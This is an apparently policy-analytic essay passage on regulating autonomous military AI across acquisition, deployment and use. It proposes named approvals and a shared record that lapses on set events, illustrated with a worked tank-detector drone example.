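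If the drones save everything but hurried annotators mark any picture without a report as "no tank", the result is worse, because retraining then pushes the weights towards ignoring covered tanks. A rule on what drones must record in combat therefore affects development as much as use, and engineers have to provide the storage when they design the drone. A regulator who looked only at purchases would have no reason to ask about that storage.

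This is a strong argument against approving a system only once. It is a weaker argument against separate approvals, because people still make separate decisions during the life cycle. One person decides to share the footage, another installs the new weights, and a commander launches the drone.

### Duties without a date or an owner

A continuous duty may never force anyone to decide, whereas an official who handles an export licence has to sign it or refuse it. The A Coruña document recommends that states "consider" risk assessments before deployment and use, then update them regularly as systems and threats evolve. If a ministry last updated its assessment fourteen months ago and has changed the software fourteen times since, it has probably fallen short, but nobody can name the day it did or the official who should have acted.

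Duties are easily lost when nobody is responsible for them, as with the three Pentagon projects that did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems in service. REAIM partly addresses this by encouraging clear chains of command and a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. But this officer would only coordinate departments and promote good practice, with no power to stop a weapon. The 2023 declaration is firmer because it calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems.

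Broad wording also makes breaches hard to establish. The US government wrote the declaration's call for "appropriate and rigorous" testing across a system's life cycle, but in January 2026 the Pentagon listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. If another endorsing state thought this went against the declaration, it had no body to complain to, and the Pentagon could have replied that it was the judge of what was appropriate.

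The endorsements fit the suspicion that vague texts win more support, though not perfectly. The summits lost endorsements when they moved from principles to putting them into practice, while support for the UN resolutions grew slightly, from 167 states in 2025 to 171 in committee in 2026. But the American position on international AI rules changed over the same period, and the United States rejected the UN text as well, even though that text was not demanding. Some of the loss at A Coruña was probably due to politics and would have happened with any wording.

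Supporters can fairly reply that weak texts have often come before strong ones, as they did for mines. A life-cycle duty can also be enforceable. The FDA can enforce its advance plans for medical software because they specify the permitted changes and the tests, and because it is independent of the manufacturer. The military documents neither list permitted changes nor provide for an independent regulator.

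### Three approvals and one record

The two approaches can be combined. Acquisition, deployment and use would each keep a separate approval by a named person, so that somebody has to decide at each stage. A single record would cover the system through all three stages, and events specified in advance would suspend an approval until the person responsible for it signed again. REAIM contains many of the parts of this arrangement, including audit trails, individual responsibility and "defined use cases" for which a system has passed its tests, but it does not propose the arrangement itself.

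After the legal review, a procurement official would approve the acquisition and state what the ministry may use the system for. The head of the service would approve one version, with particular settings, for particular units. The commander would approve each operation after comparing the place, time and likely targets with the conditions in the record. Each would have to read the earlier entries before signing.

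The record would contain the fingerprint of every version, the origin of its training data, the test results, the approved conditions and settings, and a log of incidents.

| Event | Approval that lapses |
|---|---|
| Any change to the weights or settings | Deployment |
| A new kind of target, new terrain or a change in who selects the target | Acquisition and deployment |
| The detector misses 5 or more of 20 tanks that people have identified independently | Deployment |
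| A strike on a civilian object | Use in similar operations, until an inquiry reports |
| A request to share the model or its combat data | None, but the procurement official must approve the transfer |
| Six months without a new deployment approval | Deployment |

The last row sets a date, which a continuous duty lacks. The row on missed tanks needs a threshold that separates bad luck from a real change. If a detector still recognises 95 per cent of tanks, and its results are independent, it will miss 5 or more out of 20 only about once in 400 batches. After the enemy has covered half of its tanks, the detector recognises 67.5 per cent overall. It then has an 83 per cent chance of missing 5 or more in the first batch, and a 97 per cent chance of doing so at least once in two batches.

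### One detector from purchase to combat and back

In March, a ministry buys the tank detector from a foreign company to use in drones that select their own targets. In tests in daylight, in open country and without snow, it recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. The procurement official approves it for attacks on armoured vehicles in those conditions and records the fingerprint of version 1. The contract forbids the company from changing an installed version on its own.

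In April, the head of the army approves version 1 for 200 drones with a reporting threshold of 0.9. A month later, a commander wants to send some of the drones over a farm road at night. The record contains no night tests, so the commander waits until morning. A purchase licence filed at the ministry would not have helped the commander make that decision.

The metal sheets appear in June. Pilots flying other drones identify 20 tanks, and the detector misses 7 of them. The deployment approval lapses that evening. The army keeps flying the drones under an existing approval for piloted use, with a pilot choosing each target.

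The ministry wants to send the footage to the company. This is a transfer, so the procurement official has to agree. The official checks that the footage includes tanks the detector missed and insists that the company not pass the footage on. The company retrains the detector and delivers version 2 in July.

Version 2 recognises 90 per cent of the covered tanks and as many ordinary ones as before. But the combat footage contained few civilian vehicles, and version 2 mistakes 4 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks, many of them lorries carrying sheet metal. On a road with 2 tanks and 20 other vehicles an hour, version 1 would now report 1.35 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles an hour, so 13 per cent of its reports would be wrong. Version 2 would report 1.85 tanks and 0.8 civilian vehicles, so 30 per cent would be wrong. A service that counted only the tanks it found would have installed version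 2. The head of the army compares version 2 with the March results and approves it only for drones whose pilots choose every target.

In August, a pilot accepts a wrong report and hits a lorry. The log shows that version 2 was in use, the score was 0.93 and the pilot decided after four seconds. Similar operations stop during the inquiry, which recommends looking at each target for longer. The pictures of the lorry go into the training data for version 3, and the head of the army has to decide again.

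### Where the combined design would still fail

If the foreign company sells version 2 to another army, or somebody steals the file, the new owner may not receive the record and may never learn about the lorries. A contract can require the company to supply the record with every copy it provides, but this does not cover stolen copies.

The June warning also depended on pilots seeing the tanks themselves. Where jamming cuts the video link, the tanks that the detector misses may go unnoticed. The count of missed tanks would then stay at zero while the detector got worse, until the six months ran out. A few piloted reconnaissance flights over the same ground would help, at some risk to the aircraft.

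In a losing war, the ministry that wrote the list of events can also suspend it. A waiver would at least leave a signed record for a later inquiry, but it would not stop the next attack. An independent regulator might refuse the waiver, but few governments would give a regulator that power over their army in wartime.

Other states would have little to rely on unless they had agreed among themselves on the approvals and the events. REAIM encourages governments to share their oversight arrangements and review methods voluntarily, "where consistent with national security". Even with an agreement, a foreign inspector could not be sure that the army had recorded every strike on a civilian vehicle.

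The design suits a tank detector much better than a general language model that helps to plan attacks. If a new version of the language model came out every month, the deployment approval would lapse each time, and reviewers would soon be tempted to approve new versions without checking them. Counting missed tanks works because a tank is either there or not. When a planning model recommends striking a bridge before a depot, nobody may find out whether striking the depot first would have been better, so the army has no comparable count of errors to trigger a review.
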